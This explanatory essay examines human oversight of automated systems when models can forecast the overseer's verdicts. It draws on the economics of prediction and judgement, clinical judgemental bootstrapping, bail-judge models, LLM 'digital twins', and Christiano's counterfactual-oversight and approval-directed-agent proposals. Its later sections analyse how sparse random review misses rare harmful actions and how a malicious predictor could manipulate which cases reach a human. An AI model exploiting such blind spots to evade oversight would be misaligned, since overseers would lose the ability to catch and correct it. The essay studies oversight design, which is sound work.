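# Human oversight when models can predict the overseer's judgement

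## Prediction, judgement and what an overseer adds

Human oversight of an automated system means that a person, the overseer, has formal authority to approve, correct or stop what the system does. A verdict is the overseer's decision on a single case. For example, a radiologist signs off a scan that software has already read, a bank clerk releases or blocks a payment that a fraud filter has flagged, or a programmer allows or refuses a command from a coding agent (a program that writes and runs code by itself).

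A common argument for human oversight is that machines predict while people judge. Its best-known version is in *Prediction Machines* (2018) and related papers by Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, three economists at the University of Toronto. But given enough records of what a person has approved, a model can also estimate what that person will approve next. We call any such model a verdict predictor. Once one exists, it is no longer obvious what the overseer contributes apart from a signature.

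The dispute depends on how prediction and judgement are defined. *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) defines prediction as using information one has to produce information one lacks. That includes tomorrow's weather, the right label for a photograph, and how a person would decide. Judgement is working out what the possible results of an action are worth when nobody has been able to write this down in advance.

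*Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019), a companion chapter, puts the same idea in the notation of decision theory. Someone chooses an action x without knowing the state of the world θ, and the result is worth u(x, θ). A prediction reduces their uncertainty about θ. In the chapter, a person has to spend time and effort discovering u, which textbooks normally take as given. The chapter calls this process of discovery judgement.

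The chapter's example is a card payment that may be fraudulent. Suppose the machine predicts a 3% chance of fraud. Whether to refuse the payment still depends on the cost of letting a fraud through and the cost of turning away an honest customer. At 3%, refusing is right only if the first cost is more than about 32 times the second. Finding out whether the ratio is nearer 10 or 100 is a matter of judgement, which the chapter says "is not a prediction problem".

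### A model with hidden opportunities and hidden costs

The 2018 paper, published in a journal in 2019, examines whether better prediction makes judgement more or less valuable. Suppose a loan officer can either buy bonds or lend. Bonds pay a certain S. Lending pays R if the borrower is sound and r if not, where R > S > r and the two cases are equally likely. The average of R and r is below S, so an officer with no further information buys bonds. With probability e, a machine reveals whether the borrower is sound. Otherwise it gives no signal.

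Judgement concerns features of the loan that nobody wrote into the payoffs. With probability ρ/2, the loan has a hidden opportunity that adds Δ to R (for example, the borrower will bring other business). With the same probability, it has a hidden cost that subtracts Δ from R. The two never occur together. The model assumes that Δ is large enough that an opportunity makes lending worthwhile even when the borrower's soundness is unknown, and a cost makes lending a mistake even when the borrower is certainly sound.

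For example, if R = 10, S = 6, r = 0, Δ = 5 and ρ = 0.4, blind lending pays 5 on average, so the officer buys bonds and gets 6. With the machine alone, the expected payoff is 6 + 2e, which rises from 6 to 8 as prediction improves.

When the machine gives no signal, an officer who never misses a hidden opportunity has a 0.2 chance of finding one. Lending is then worth the average of 15 and 0, which is 7.5, or 1.5 more than the bonds. When the machine gives a signal, spotting the opportunity changes nothing, because a sound borrower gets the loan and an unsound one is refused either way. This skill is therefore worth 0.2 × 1.5 × (1 − e), or 0.3(1 − e).

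The opposite is true of an officer who never misses a hidden cost. Without a signal, the money goes into bonds anyway, so noticing a cost changes nothing. The skill helps only when the machine has reported a sound borrower, which happens with probability e/2. In a fifth of those cases, lending would yield 5 and bonds yield 6, so the officer gains 1 by choosing bonds. The skill is therefore worth 0.1e on average.

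As prediction improves and spreads, the first skill becomes less valuable and the second more valuable, so overseers are increasingly useful for finding reasons to say no.

This is narrower than the claim usually attached to the theory. In *The Simple Economics of Machine Intelligence* (2016), Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb told managers that cheaper prediction would raise the value of all human judgement. It does not in the example, where an officer with both skills adds 0.3 − 0.2e, which falls from 0.3 to 0.1 as the machine improves. The 2018 paper shows that, for someone equally good at spotting both, judgement gains from better prediction only if the possible loss, S − r, is more than twice the possible gain, R − S. Here S − r is 6 and twice R − S is 8, so the condition fails. If a bad loan loses 2.5 instead of paying nothing, the condition holds, and the value of judgement rises from 0.05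 to 0.1 as the machine improves.

When e is 1, the officer in the example is flawless. The machine recommends lending in half of all cases, and a fifth of those have a hidden cost, so the officer overrides the machine in 10% of cases and goes along with it in the other 90%. A high approval rate, like that of people using coding agents, is therefore compatible with both excellent oversight and no oversight. A verdict predictor that always forecasts "goes along" would be right in 90% of cases but would miss every case in which the officer corrects the machine.

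It is not settled whether a good overseer makes a less accurate machine acceptable. The 2018 paper assumes that designers can have predictions more often only by making each less reliable. It finds that, when Δ is at least as large as R − r, someone better at spotting hidden costs should accept that trade-off, because their caution limits the damage when the machine wrongly predicts good news. The 2019 chapter uses a different model and reaches the opposite conclusion, that accuracy matters more relative to frequency as judgement improves. Neither result looks safe as a general rule. Bryan and Gans (2026), in *Training AI for When Humans Will Use It*, study the related problem of how to train a model whose predictions people will combine with their own checks, and conclude that maximising its accuracy in isolation is generally not best.

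### Formal and real authority

The discussion so far concerns a single decision that has the overseer's full attention, but most overseers have many decisions to make. The 2018 paper borrows a distinction from Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, who in 1997 separated formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their setting, a busy superior holds formal authority while a well-informed subordinate acquires some real authority. Agrawal and his co-authors replace the subordinate with a machine.

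Cases now differ in Δ, the size of what judgement might uncover. A person who monitors more kinds of case becomes worse at noticing hidden costs in any of them. Where the person does not monitor, the prediction alone determines the action and, in the paper's terms, the machine has real authority.

With the same loan figures and e = 1, suppose there are two equally common kinds of loan, one with Δ = 5 and the other with Δ = 9. An officer who catches every hidden cost gains 0.1 per loan on the first kind and 0.5 on the second. An officer who watches only the second kind catches 90% of its hidden costs, while one who watches both kinds catches 60%. For each pair of loans, one of each kind, watching both gains 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.36, and watching only the second kind gains 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The officer therefore does better to leave the first kind to the machine, even though looking at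 any one of those loans would have improved the decision.

The general result also has a cut-off value of Δ, below which the machine is in control and above which the person is. This follows from the person allocating attention well. It doesn't require anyone to change a rule or an organisation chart, and it doesn't depend on laziness, error or a machine with purposes of its own.

In this model, better prediction raises the cut-off and so hands more decisions to the machine, provided a certain condition holds. The loan example meets that condition as long as the officer is no better at spotting costs than opportunities. The cut-off also rises if high-stakes cases become more common, because the person then does better to concentrate harder on those cases and leave more of the rest to the machine. The person intervenes more often but within a narrower range of decisions, even though a more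 complicated world might seem to need human control over a wider range.

These results may not hold for real overseers, because the theorems assume an overseer who divides attention optimally and whose judgement, when exercised, is always correct. The paper acknowledges that real judgement has biases. A real overseer may also put the cut-off in the wrong place, which the model does not cover.

### When interventions become training data

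The paper ends with a conjecture that casts doubt on its own starting point. Each time a person intervenes because of a hidden cost, the machine gains a data point. With enough of these, it may learn to predict when such costs arise and stop recommending the risky action in similar circumstances. Prediction would then have replaced judgement at the margin. In the loan example, a machine that had learned to recognise every hidden cost would earn 8.1 by itself at e = 1, and the officer would add nothing.

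Agrawal and colleagues suggest that designers could pursue this deliberately by issuing predictions more often, to draw out more human reactions, and sometimes withholding them. Withholding helps because, in their model, when the machine gives a signal, a person who spots an opportunity doesn't change the decision, which leaves no trace to learn from. They name three limits. Some events, such as presidential elections, are too rare to supply enough examples. Privacy keeps some of the relevant information out of the data. Training also requires a willing trainer, and workers who expect the machine to replace them have reason to sabotage the training.

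The conjecture and the result on attention together create a fourth difficulty. Nobody examines loans below the cut-off, so nobody intervenes. In the log, these loans look the same as loans that someone examined and passed. A machine that learns from interventions would treat both as approvals, even though no human had judged the unexamined loans.

Readers of the 2016 article had noticed the larger problem two years earlier. The article described how engineers turned driving into a prediction problem by training a system on the question "What would a human driver do?" instead of writing rules. One commenter asked why the same approach would not work in ethics, since a bot that can predict the human consensus on a moral question can simply adopt that consensus. Another identified the central difficulty, which is that predictions about the state of the world complement judgement, while a prediction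 of the human's action substitutes for it. Agrawal and Goldfarb had partly conceded this in the article, writing that the line between prediction and judgement "isn't clear cut".

The book also takes both positions on whether machines can provide judgement. A review by Bayesian Investor Blog (2019) quotes its claim that prediction machines do not provide judgement and that "Only humans do"; the reviewer guessed that the authors were picturing the next five or ten years. But the book's chapter *Predicting Judgment*, which O'Reilly carries online, starts from the thousands of small decisions in driving, such as braking gently enough for the passengers' comfort. Coding a judgement for each one is impractical, so developers train the vehicle instead.

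The authors have not settled on one answer since. Euchner and Agrawal (2025), in *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, report Agrawal's view that only people can weigh values, preferences and trade-offs. In an undated UX Magazine interview, *What AI as Cheap Prediction Means for Enterprise*, Gans calls weighing the consequences of different errors uniquely human, and returns to the worry about workers who train their own replacements. He also describes a start-up he runs with a colleague, which provides a sort of digital twin of a professor to answer students' questions. He estimates that its answers are 99% the sort he would give, and much more polite. These answers are forecasts of what one particular person would say, and students use them in that person's place, though answering students is not quite the same as passing verdicts.

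Goldfarb has moved furthest. Asked in 2026 whether prediction eats judgement as models improve, he agreed that "with enough data, you can learn to predict judgment", and that people then move up to higher-level decisions. His limits in Justified Posteriors' *Avi Goldfarb on Prediction Machines* overlap only partly with those of 2018. There may never be enough data on some kinds of judgement. Tastes change. And nobody observes what would have happened had the person chosen otherwise. (One of the hosts objected that humans have that last problem too, and Goldfarb agreed.)

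Goldfarb's example of higher-level judgement is an executive at a large healthcare organisation who used to build AI tools. Now 20 or more people a week offer the executive one, and the executive picks one or two, knowing which decisions colleagues will hand over and which they will fight to keep. Goldfarb thinks choosing a vendor also means trusting it to judge what matters. When a host said this sounded like a good job for an AI, Goldfarb agreed that it could be in principle, but not soon.

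Goldfarb argues that however good prediction gets, machines built to serve people will still need people to tell them what they want. That seems right, but it differs in kind from the other reasons. Scarce data and shifting tastes might make a forecast of someone's judgement inaccurate, whereas the fact that the wants are the person's own is a reason to ask them even when the forecast is good.

Goldfarb credits the idea of predicting judgement to the economist Andrea Prat's published comment on the 2019 chapter, but Prat argues nearly the reverse there. Prat (2019), in *Comment on "Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity"*, holds that judgement "cannot be solved through the analysis of big data". The example is a university that uses AI to choose applicants. Past records can be used to forecast an applicant's grades, but not what admitting people with high grades does for the university over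 decades, because no one has worked out how grades bear on that goal. Prat adds that applicants will change what they submit once they learn how the algorithm chooses, so past data will no longer describe the process. Models that predict verdicts have a similar limit, since a model could copy the admissions officers perfectly and still repeat their failure to ask how grades serve the university's goals.

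In *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) find that "opportunity judgment" always complements tools that extend mental abilities. This doesn't reverse their 2018 finding that judgement about opportunities loses value as prediction improves, because the term has changed meaning. It now means recognising a chance to start or improve a process, whereas the 2018 sense covered spotting an upside in a loan already under consideration. The older concept is closer to what the 2025 paper calls "payoff judgment", knowing which action to take in a given state, and the two papers agree that this may or may not complement the tools.

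People have begun to test the conjecture. Every's *Can AI Learn Good Judgment?* (2026) describes the media company's attempt to copy one narrow part of the work of its editor in chief, Kate Lee. Prompts and style guides had captured the rules Lee could state, but not what she does when they conflict. So her colleague Dan Shipper fine-tuned three or four models on 30,027 of her past suggestions, gave them sentences she had already edited, with her changes hidden, and compared their edits with hers. Shipper's standard for success is that a model catches nine in ten of her edits, that she accepts nine in ten of its suggestions as written, and that it never introduces a serious error. In June 2026 that was still a target. The standard is sensible because high average agreement can't make up for a rare serious error.

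### Four things a tool may forecast

"The model predicts what the human would say" can mean several things, and arguments about oversight often go wrong by switching between these meanings. The card payment example shows how they differ.

| What the tool forecasts | In the case of the card payment | What would show the forecast wrong |
|---|---|---|
| An outcome in the world | Is this payment fraudulent? | The cardholder's later report, or its absence |
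| The overseer's quick verdict | Will the clerk on duty click "release"? | The click |
| The overseer's considered verdict | Would that clerk release it after phoning the customer and reading the account history? | A full review of the case by the same clerk |
| The usual verdict of peers | What do the bank's clerks mostly do with payments like this one? | A count of their decisions |

The 2018 model and the slogan about complements concern forecasts of outcomes. Such forecasts don't settle how much each outcome is worth, so the overseer has something to add even when the forecast is perfect. Forecasts of a person's judgement already include somebody's valuation of the outcomes. If the tool's output is "the clerk would release this", there is no later step at which the clerk weighs a lost customer against a fraud.

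Most logs contain quick verdicts because they take very little effort to collect. A model trained on them reproduces the effects of everything that influenced the clicks, including tiredness and a queue of forty more payments. If the clerk releases every payment unread, a model can predict the clerk's clicks perfectly without providing any information about the payments.

A bank, a patient or a court generally wants a considered verdict, which takes a lot of work to obtain. The research group Ought worked on this problem in 2017 and 2018. *Predicting Slow Judgments* uses the example of a politician's claim to have cut the size of a state government. Anyone can guess at once whether the claim is true, but being confident takes research. If each careful answer takes five hours, so does each training example. The project therefore collected many quick judgements and a few slow ones, and used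 the quick ones as noisy evidence in models meant to predict the slow ones. This should work where quick judgements err at random. But they sometimes err in a consistent direction, and those are also the cases where careful oversight would have made a difference. Adding more quick judgements then only makes the model more confident in the wrong answer, and only the few slow judgements can correct it.

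Peers' verdicts are easier to gather in bulk, and averaging them reduces the effect of one person's bad days, but also of one person's good reasons for disagreeing. A clerk who blocks a payment that most colleagues would release may be careless, or may be the first to notice a new kind of fraud, and a forecast of the usual verdict cannot distinguish the two. Real tools often blend these targets. Developers train reward models to score a language model's outputs as human raters would, commonly by pooling fairly quick comparisons from many people. Every's copy-editing models are unusual in being designed to predict one named person's judgement.

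An overseer who has a forecast may rubber-stamp the case, which means approving it without examining it, so that the approval carries no information about the case. An officer who approves every loan below the attention cut-off without examining it is rubber-stamping, and may be right to. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. It is harder to detect than rubber-stamping, even for the overseer, who may have read the file and sincerely believe that they reached the conclusion themselves.

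A human verdict is decisive if the person forms it independently of the forecast and it can change the outcome. A clerk's verdict on a payment is not decisive if the clerk decides before seeing the forecast but the payment system ignores their "block". Nor is it decisive if the clerk can stop payments but reads the forecast first each time and keeps agreeing with it.

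## Clinicians outperformed by models of their own judgement (1970)

Verdict predictors are much older than language models. *Judgmental Bootstrapping* (Armstrong, 2001) describes a 1917 study in which Hughes fitted an equation to experts' ratings of 500 ears of corn. The equation closely matched the experts' ratings but had little relation to the eventual yield, and its weights showed that the experts gave too much importance to the length of the ear. Psychologists later named the method judgemental bootstrapping because it seems to let experts lift themselves by their own bootstraps.

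Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, asked whether such an equation could be more accurate than the person whose ratings it copies. One example is a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre who rates how much danger each caller is in but only occasionally learns what happened to them, so a model can't be trained on outcomes. The psychologist's ratings also vary with boredom, fatigue and illness, so the same caller might get a different rating on another day. This random error can only reduce accuracy. An equation that reproduced the psychologist's general policy without the error should therefore be more accurate, even though it was trained only on the psychologist's ratings.

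Testing this required a task with known answers, so Goldberg reused data from another psychologist, Paul Meehl. Meehl had asked 29 clinical psychologists to each rate the personality-test profiles of 861 psychiatric patients on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. Every patient had a clear diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis, and each profile consisted of 11 scores from a questionnaire, the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory.

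For each psychologist, Goldberg ran a linear regression of the ratings on the 11 scores, without using the true diagnoses. This produced a model of the psychologist's judgement, a weighted sum of the scores. Goldberg then compared the ratings and the model's output with the diagnoses. The typical psychologist's ratings correlated .28 with the diagnoses, and the typical model's output correlated .31. The model did better than its psychologist in 25 of 29 cases, and no psychologist beat their model by a sizable margin. This was surprising because clinicians believed that psychosis showed up in particular combinations of scores, which a weighted sum ignores.

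In the economists' terms, the psychologists were predicting, because they didn't know the diagnosis and nobody asked them how bad it would be to miss a psychosis. The correct diagnosis therefore didn't depend on the psychologist whose verdicts the model copied.

### When the model beats the person

Goldberg's explanation uses the lens model, a framework from the psychologist Egon Brunswik for studying how people infer a fact from imperfect cues. It splits the diagnosis into the part that the best weighted sum of the scores can predict and a remainder. It then splits the psychologist's ratings in the same way. Four numbers describe how the pieces relate:

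- Rₑ is the correlation between the diagnosis and the best weighted sum of the scores for predicting it.
- Rₛ is the correlation between the ratings and the best weighted sum of the scores for predicting them.
- G is the correlation between those two weighted sums. It equals 1 if the psychologist weights the scores as the best formula would.
- C is the correlation between the two remainders. It is positive if the psychologist picks up something real that a weighted sum cannot express, such as a telling combination of scores.

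A regression remainder has no correlation with any weighted sum of the same cues. The ratings can therefore match the diagnosis only through the two sums or through the two remainders, and the psychologist's accuracy is

r = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

The model of the psychologist is the weighted sum alone. That makes Rₛ equal to 1, the second term disappears, and the model's accuracy is G·Rₑ. Subtracting one from the other gives

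model − person = G·Rₑ·(1 − Rₛ) − C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

The first term is the gain from applying the policy consistently, and the second is the loss of any valid insight that the weighted sum leaves out. The model outperforms the clinician when the gain exceeds the loss.

| | Typical psychologist | Average of all 29 |
|---|---|---|
| G | .68 | .72 |
| Rₑ | .46 | .46 |
| Rₛ | .77 | .89 |
| C | .08 | .13 |
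| Gain from consistency | .072 | .036 |
| Loss of non-linear insight | .046 | .052 |
| Accuracy of the human ratings | .28 | .35 |
| Accuracy of the model | .31 | .33 |

The typical equation predicted the psychologist's ratings far from perfectly (Rₛ = .77). It still outperformed the psychologist because so little of the variation it missed in the ratings was valid.

Averaging all 29 ratings of each profile gave .35, better than the typical psychologist or the typical model. Modelling this average made it slightly less accurate. Different people's random errors partly cancel in an average, which left less error for the equation to remove. Insight that several psychologists share does not cancel, which would explain why C went up. Goldberg suggested that pooling opinions may generally improve accuracy more than modelling does, although it takes up everyone's time on every case.

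An equation can perform well on the cases used to build it just by fitting their quirks. Goldberg therefore refitted the models on part of the data and compared them with the psychologists on the rest. Models built from half the profiles did better than the psychologists in 86% of these comparisons. The figure was 79% for models built from a seventh of the profiles (123) and 72% for those built from a tenth (86). So a model built from fewer than a hundred of a psychologist's verdicts usually did better than the psychologist, though the average margin was only .02 or .03. Goldberg concluded that it would rarely, if ever, be worthwhile to keep employing the person instead of the model.

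### Errors that the model keeps

The improvement is small compared with what the 11 scores allow. Their best weighted sum reaches .46, and a simple formula that adds three of the scores and subtracts two others reaches .44. A model of the typical psychologist raises .28 by only .03. The remaining .15 of the gap to .46 is there because G was .68 instead of 1. The psychologists consistently gave the scores the wrong weights, and the models reproduced those weights.

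Goldberg quotes a warning from Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser, two specialists in psychological testing, that if judges share a misconception about some piece of information, a model of them will contain it too. Armstrong found an example among military interviewers in Israel, who predicted which conscripts would succeed. Researchers checked the predictions against later disciplinary offences. The interviewers gave credit for independence, which has no obvious connection with staying out of trouble. Their predictions had a correlation of .230 with the outcome, and the models' predictions had one of .216. The models did better than the judges in eight of the review's eleven comparisons, tied in two, and did worse only in this one.

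Inconsistency can be useful when the rule is wrong. Armstrong's example is academic referees, who tend to reject surprising findings. A perfectly consistent referee would never accept such findings, so researchers who have them benefit from unreliable referees. Likewise, an overseer with a bad rule may sometimes depart from it, while a verdict predictor trained on that overseer will apply it every time.

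These models may also capture little that is specific to the individual expert. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes a test in which Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan drew the size of each score's weight at random, 10,000 times, but made sure that each score counted in the right direction. On Goldberg's data, these random equations averaged .30, almost the same as the models of the psychologists, while equal weights did better, at .34. In the four other studies that Dawes compared, equal weights beat the models of the judges in all four and random weights did so in three.

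Dawes concluded that experts are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. In one study, doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity of each case. Their ratings had virtually no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a regression on the same doctors' coded features did predict survival. If an expert's choice of features matters so much more than the weight they give each one, a model that forecasts outcomes well may have learned very little about that particular expert.

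A model also cannot use a cue that nobody coded. Meehl called these "broken leg cues". An equation that rates racehorses from their past results will rate a horse highly even if it has just broken a leg, though anyone at the track can see the injury. The hidden costs in Agrawal and colleagues' loan example are also broken leg cues. Armstrong thought the danger of missing such cues was obvious in principle but knew of no researcher who had found it serious.

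Larger reviews suggest that it does matter somewhat. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) collected results from 259 tasks. People's accuracy averaged .55 and their models' .64, but the models' advantage was smaller when people had to find or assess the cues themselves. C averaged .13 in those tasks, compared with .03 when the experimenter supplied the cues, so people were probably using information that the researchers had not recorded.

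The gap also narrows with expertise. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, found that models were more accurate in 42 of 52 tasks. The average gain was .12 over novices but only .03 over experts (95% confidence interval −.07 to .10), so it isn't clear that a model of an expert is generally more accurate than the expert. The reviews also cover many of the same studies, and both of the larger ones calculate the model's accuracy from the lens model equation instead of testing it on new cases, which probably overstates that accuracy.

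### Bail judges and their predicted selves

Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, made a similar comparison using machine learning and real decisions. Judges in New York City decide whether to jail defendants until trial or release them. Under state law, they must consider only the risk that a defendant will fail to return to court. The researchers trained one algorithm to predict that risk from case records. They trained a second, which they call the predicted judge, to predict whether the judges would jail a defendant, using no data on what defendants did after release.

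Nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. The researchers therefore began with defendants whom the most lenient fifth of judges had released, since these defendants' later behaviour was on record. They simulated jailing more of this group, starting with the defendants the predicted judge was most likely to jail, and compared the results with those of stricter judges. The next fifth of judges jailed 6.6 percentage points more defendants than the most lenient fifth and had 9.9% fewer failures to appear. Using the predicted judge to choose whom to jail could have achieved the same reduction by jailing 4.7 points more, or a 13.4% reduction by jailing 6.6 points more.

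This algorithm learned from many judges, so its success might have come from averaging across them, as with Goldberg's group of 29. To check, the researchers trained a separate model on each judge who had heard at least 5,000 cases. Each of these models also outperformed the judges.

The judges had information that the models lacked, such as a defendant's demeanour in court. If they had used it well, they should have beaten the models. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that it mostly added noise. This weakens the case for keeping a person to spot exceptional facts that a model would miss, such as a broken leg, because a person who can notice facts outside the file will also notice irrelevant ones.

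Feedback may partly explain why unrecorded information helps in some settings and hurts in others. The models had no advantage in the four weather-forecasting tasks that Kaufmann and Wittmann include. Forecasters find out the next day whether they were right, but a bail judge never finds out whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court.

The predicted judge achieved only about half the gain of the algorithm trained on defendants' behaviour. Both algorithms used the same records, so the other half presumably reflects mistakes that the judges made consistently, if they were mistakes. A judge might knowingly release a risky defendant who would otherwise lose a job or leave a family without support. The study had no data on employment or family, and would count that decision as an error even though it reflects how the judge values the outcomes.

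Kleinberg and colleagues try to answer this with a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia, in which eight of 16 judges, chosen at random, received guidelines based on statistical predictions. Those judges moved towards the recommendations, which they would have had no reason to do if they were already weighing everything correctly. But automation bias would have produced the same shift, so the experiment can't tell us which explanation is right.

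### Language models that simulate individuals

Goldberg's equations needed a few dozen judgements on one kind of case. Language models might be able to predict what someone would say about a question they have never faced. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 1,052 American adults, each of whom gave a two-hour interview and completed surveys and behavioural experiments. In the November 2026 revision, a model given only demographic facts about a person predicted 60.4% of their answers to a standard social survey, compared with 72.8% when given their interview and other survey responses.

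When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they gave the same answer 79.5% of the time. This is a fairer standard than 100%, since random changes of mind can't be predicted. By that standard, the model looks close to the person. However, the interviews and surveys did not improve predictions of economic choices with real money at stake, which are arguably more like an overseer's verdicts than survey answers are.

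*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui et al., 2025) reported a similar result for "digital twins", language models that each answer as one of about 2,000 people, based on that person's replies to hundreds of questions. The twins predicted people's answers with 71.7% accuracy, while the people reproduced their own earlier answers with 81.7% accuracy when retested.

*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) compared the twins with a much simpler forecast that everyone will give the average answer. In its reconstruction of the test, the twins scored 72.7 and the average answer scored 75.6. The average answer also did better in the three other datasets. A forecast can therefore score high relative to retest accuracy without using any information about the individual. Of the four things a tool may forecast, what these twins produce is closest to the usual verdict of peers, presented under one person's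 name.

Ahn and colleagues then examined only how each person's answers differed from the average. About 61% of this variation was stable when people answered the same questions again, so most of it was not noise. Nearly all of the stable part was specific to particular questions, as when someone likes jazz more than most people do but dislikes cilantro. The twins recovered about a tenth of this question-specific part, while the person's own earlier answers recovered 58%. An overseer who usually agrees with colleagues but has good reason to object to one type of case differs from them in this way.

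Other tests gave similar results. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, found that twins can reproduce the average result of an experiment but provide little information about who departs from it. In one detailed example from *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), 31 models simulated 30 people's responses to the statement "I don't like changes". Most of the models inferred that anyone who had described the changes in question as irrelevant to them must dislike change. The simulated answers varied from person to person, but the models gave the high scores to the wrong people.

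A log of one overseer's approvals is closer to Goldberg's data than to these surveys, because it contains many verdicts by the same person on similar cases. A model trained on such a log might do much better than the twins. In Ahn and colleagues' data, a regression trained on other people's answers to the same question explained 15% of the variation around the average, against 5% for the language model. But more training on personal data does not reliably help. When another team fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier answers, the model's simulated answers became almost as varied as real ones, but it recovered less than half as much of the question-specific variation as before.

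## Acting on predicted approval: Christiano's human in the counterfactual loop

Goldberg thought a model could usually replace the psychologist it was built from. A milder proposal keeps the person but consults them very rarely. It comes from the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in *Human in counterfactual loop*, who starts from three familiar arrangements. A machine may act alone, it may do what a human tells it ("human in the loop"), or it may act while a human watches and can override it ("human on the loop"). In Christiano's fourth arrangement, the machine does what it thinks a human would have told it to do. Each decision goes as follows:

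1. The system flips a biased coin that comes up heads with a very small probability, such as 0.001%.
2. On heads, it sends the case and the relevant context to a human, whose reply may arrive long after the decision.
3. On heads or tails, it forecasts what the human would say if the coin came up heads.
4. It uses that forecast as if the human had actually said it.

The coin makes the forecast definite enough to check. The system predicts what reply will arrive if the coin comes up heads, and people can check that prediction whenever it does. If nobody were ever going to ask the human, what they would say would be a vague question. Even when the coin comes up heads, the human's verdict doesn't decide the case under review, because the system has already acted, so the verdict can only improve later forecasts.

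Christiano's case for the scheme is mostly about time. One person can oversee many machines, and the machines can act without waiting for a review. Because reviews are rare, each can take hours, so the system learns from careful judgements instead of quick ones. A committee, or in principle a whole electorate, could do the reviewing.

The scheme also deals with goals that nobody can fully write down. A trading system that buys whatever it expects to cost more tomorrow may buy an asset that is about to be frozen, or one that is illegal to own. No one can list every such exception in advance, but a system that predicts objections might avoid the unlisted ones too. Such a system tries to predict what Agrawal and colleagues call judgement.

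Christiano gives two reasons for never letting the probability reach zero. The first is that a person who steps in once a century will forget how to do the job. This is a weak constraint, since someone who oversees thousands of machines can stay in practice by reviewing a few decisions a day. The second is that the system needs examples to learn from. A capable system needs fewer, just as anyone who hears "Please be careful with those boxes" can guess that the speaker would object to dropping the boxes. Christiano allows that a good enough predictor might do without a real overseer, by predicting what Bob would say if he had been trained for the role.

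### Approval-directed agents

In a companion essay, *Approval directed agents*, Christiano designs an agent around such forecasts. The agent, Arthur, estimates how highly his overseer, Hugh, would rate each possible action if Hugh considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating.

Arthur therefore only does things that look good to Hugh. In chess, Arthur would play the moves that Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the best ones. Christiano answers that Hugh's deliberation is hypothetical, so the imagined Hugh can have assistants, powerful computers and plenty of time. He can also rate the small steps in Arthur's reasoning as well as the final move.

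There is a limit to how long we should imagine Hugh thinking, because someone who thought for long enough might stop caring about the real world or decide that they were living in a simulation. Christiano suggests something closer to what Hugh would say after a few hours at a desk under normal conditions. Hugh could reach different considered verdicts under different conditions, so somebody has to choose the conditions.

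The ratings also need to reflect the stakes. Suppose Arthur thinks there is a 1% chance a bridge will collapse, and believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and staying put has 0.01, so Arthur crosses. This is the same problem as in the card payment example. If Hugh instead rates a collapse at −1,000, a safe crossing at 1 and staying put at 0, crossing has an expected rating of about −9, so Arthur stays put.

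Christiano's other remedy is for Hugh to give a low rating to any crossing that Arthur didn't know to be safe. Delayed review makes that harder, because a reviewer who takes a week over a case may learn that the bridge held and approve a gamble they would have refused at the time.

### What a random sample misses

The coin scheme resembles ordinary machine learning. In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano compares it with labelling some examples, training a model on them and then deploying it. The ordinary approach can fail if the world changes or if the examples contain coincidental patterns. Under the coin scheme, any live decision might become a training example, and the system can't tell which ones will. A system that behaves well on the reviewed cases should therefore behave well on the others.

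This guarantee holds only on average. If the human is consulted on 0.001% of decisions, ten million decisions produce about 100 consultations. If all 100 replies match the forecasts, probably fewer than 3% of the forecasts are wrong, because an error rate of 3% would produce at least one mismatch 95% of the time. An error rate just under 3% would still mean almost 300,000 wrong forecasts.

Random review is worse at catching rare kinds of action. If a harmful kind arises 100 times among the ten million decisions, the expected number reviewed is 100 × 0.00001, or 0.001, so there is a 99.9% chance that no human sees any of them. For a 95% chance of a human seeing at least one, the system would have to consult a human on a random 3% or so of decisions, which is nearly 300,000 consultations. At an hour each, that is about 150 years of full-time work.

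Christiano could reply that the system doesn't need an example of every kind of harm, as with the boxes. That may be true, but the sample can't confirm it, because we would probably get the same 100 matching replies whether or not the system was right about the rare action.

It may be better to choose which cases to ask about. *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors* addresses a problem Christiano posed, in which one of several predictors is good but nobody knows which. As each question arrives, the system checks whether predictors with good records disagree significantly. If they do, it asks the human, uses the answer, and scores every predictor against it. Otherwise it acts on the consensus. If the predictors disagreed about the harmful action, the human would see the first of the 100 cases. Their verdict would also decide that case, which it never does under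 the coin scheme.

The system waits for questions to come up naturally instead of searching for the ones that divide the predictors most. If it searched, a malicious predictor could disagree on purpose about some strange question to get it put to the human, with bad results. Waiting makes this much harder, though the system may then have to stop for an answer at an awkward moment.

Disagreement between predictors can't reveal a mistake they all make, and they are likely to share mistakes if they learned from the same quick verdicts. *Approval directed agents* offers a partial remedy. When the stakes are high, Hugh should sometimes make Arthur consult the real Hugh, even if Arthur already knows the answer. Arthur will then sometimes ask when he is confident but wrong. This doesn't address rare mistakes that the predictors share and that don't look important.

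Another approach, which is still a research aim, is to use a model's internal workings to estimate how often it will fail catastrophically. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a programme to do this without relying on samples or waiting to observe a failure.

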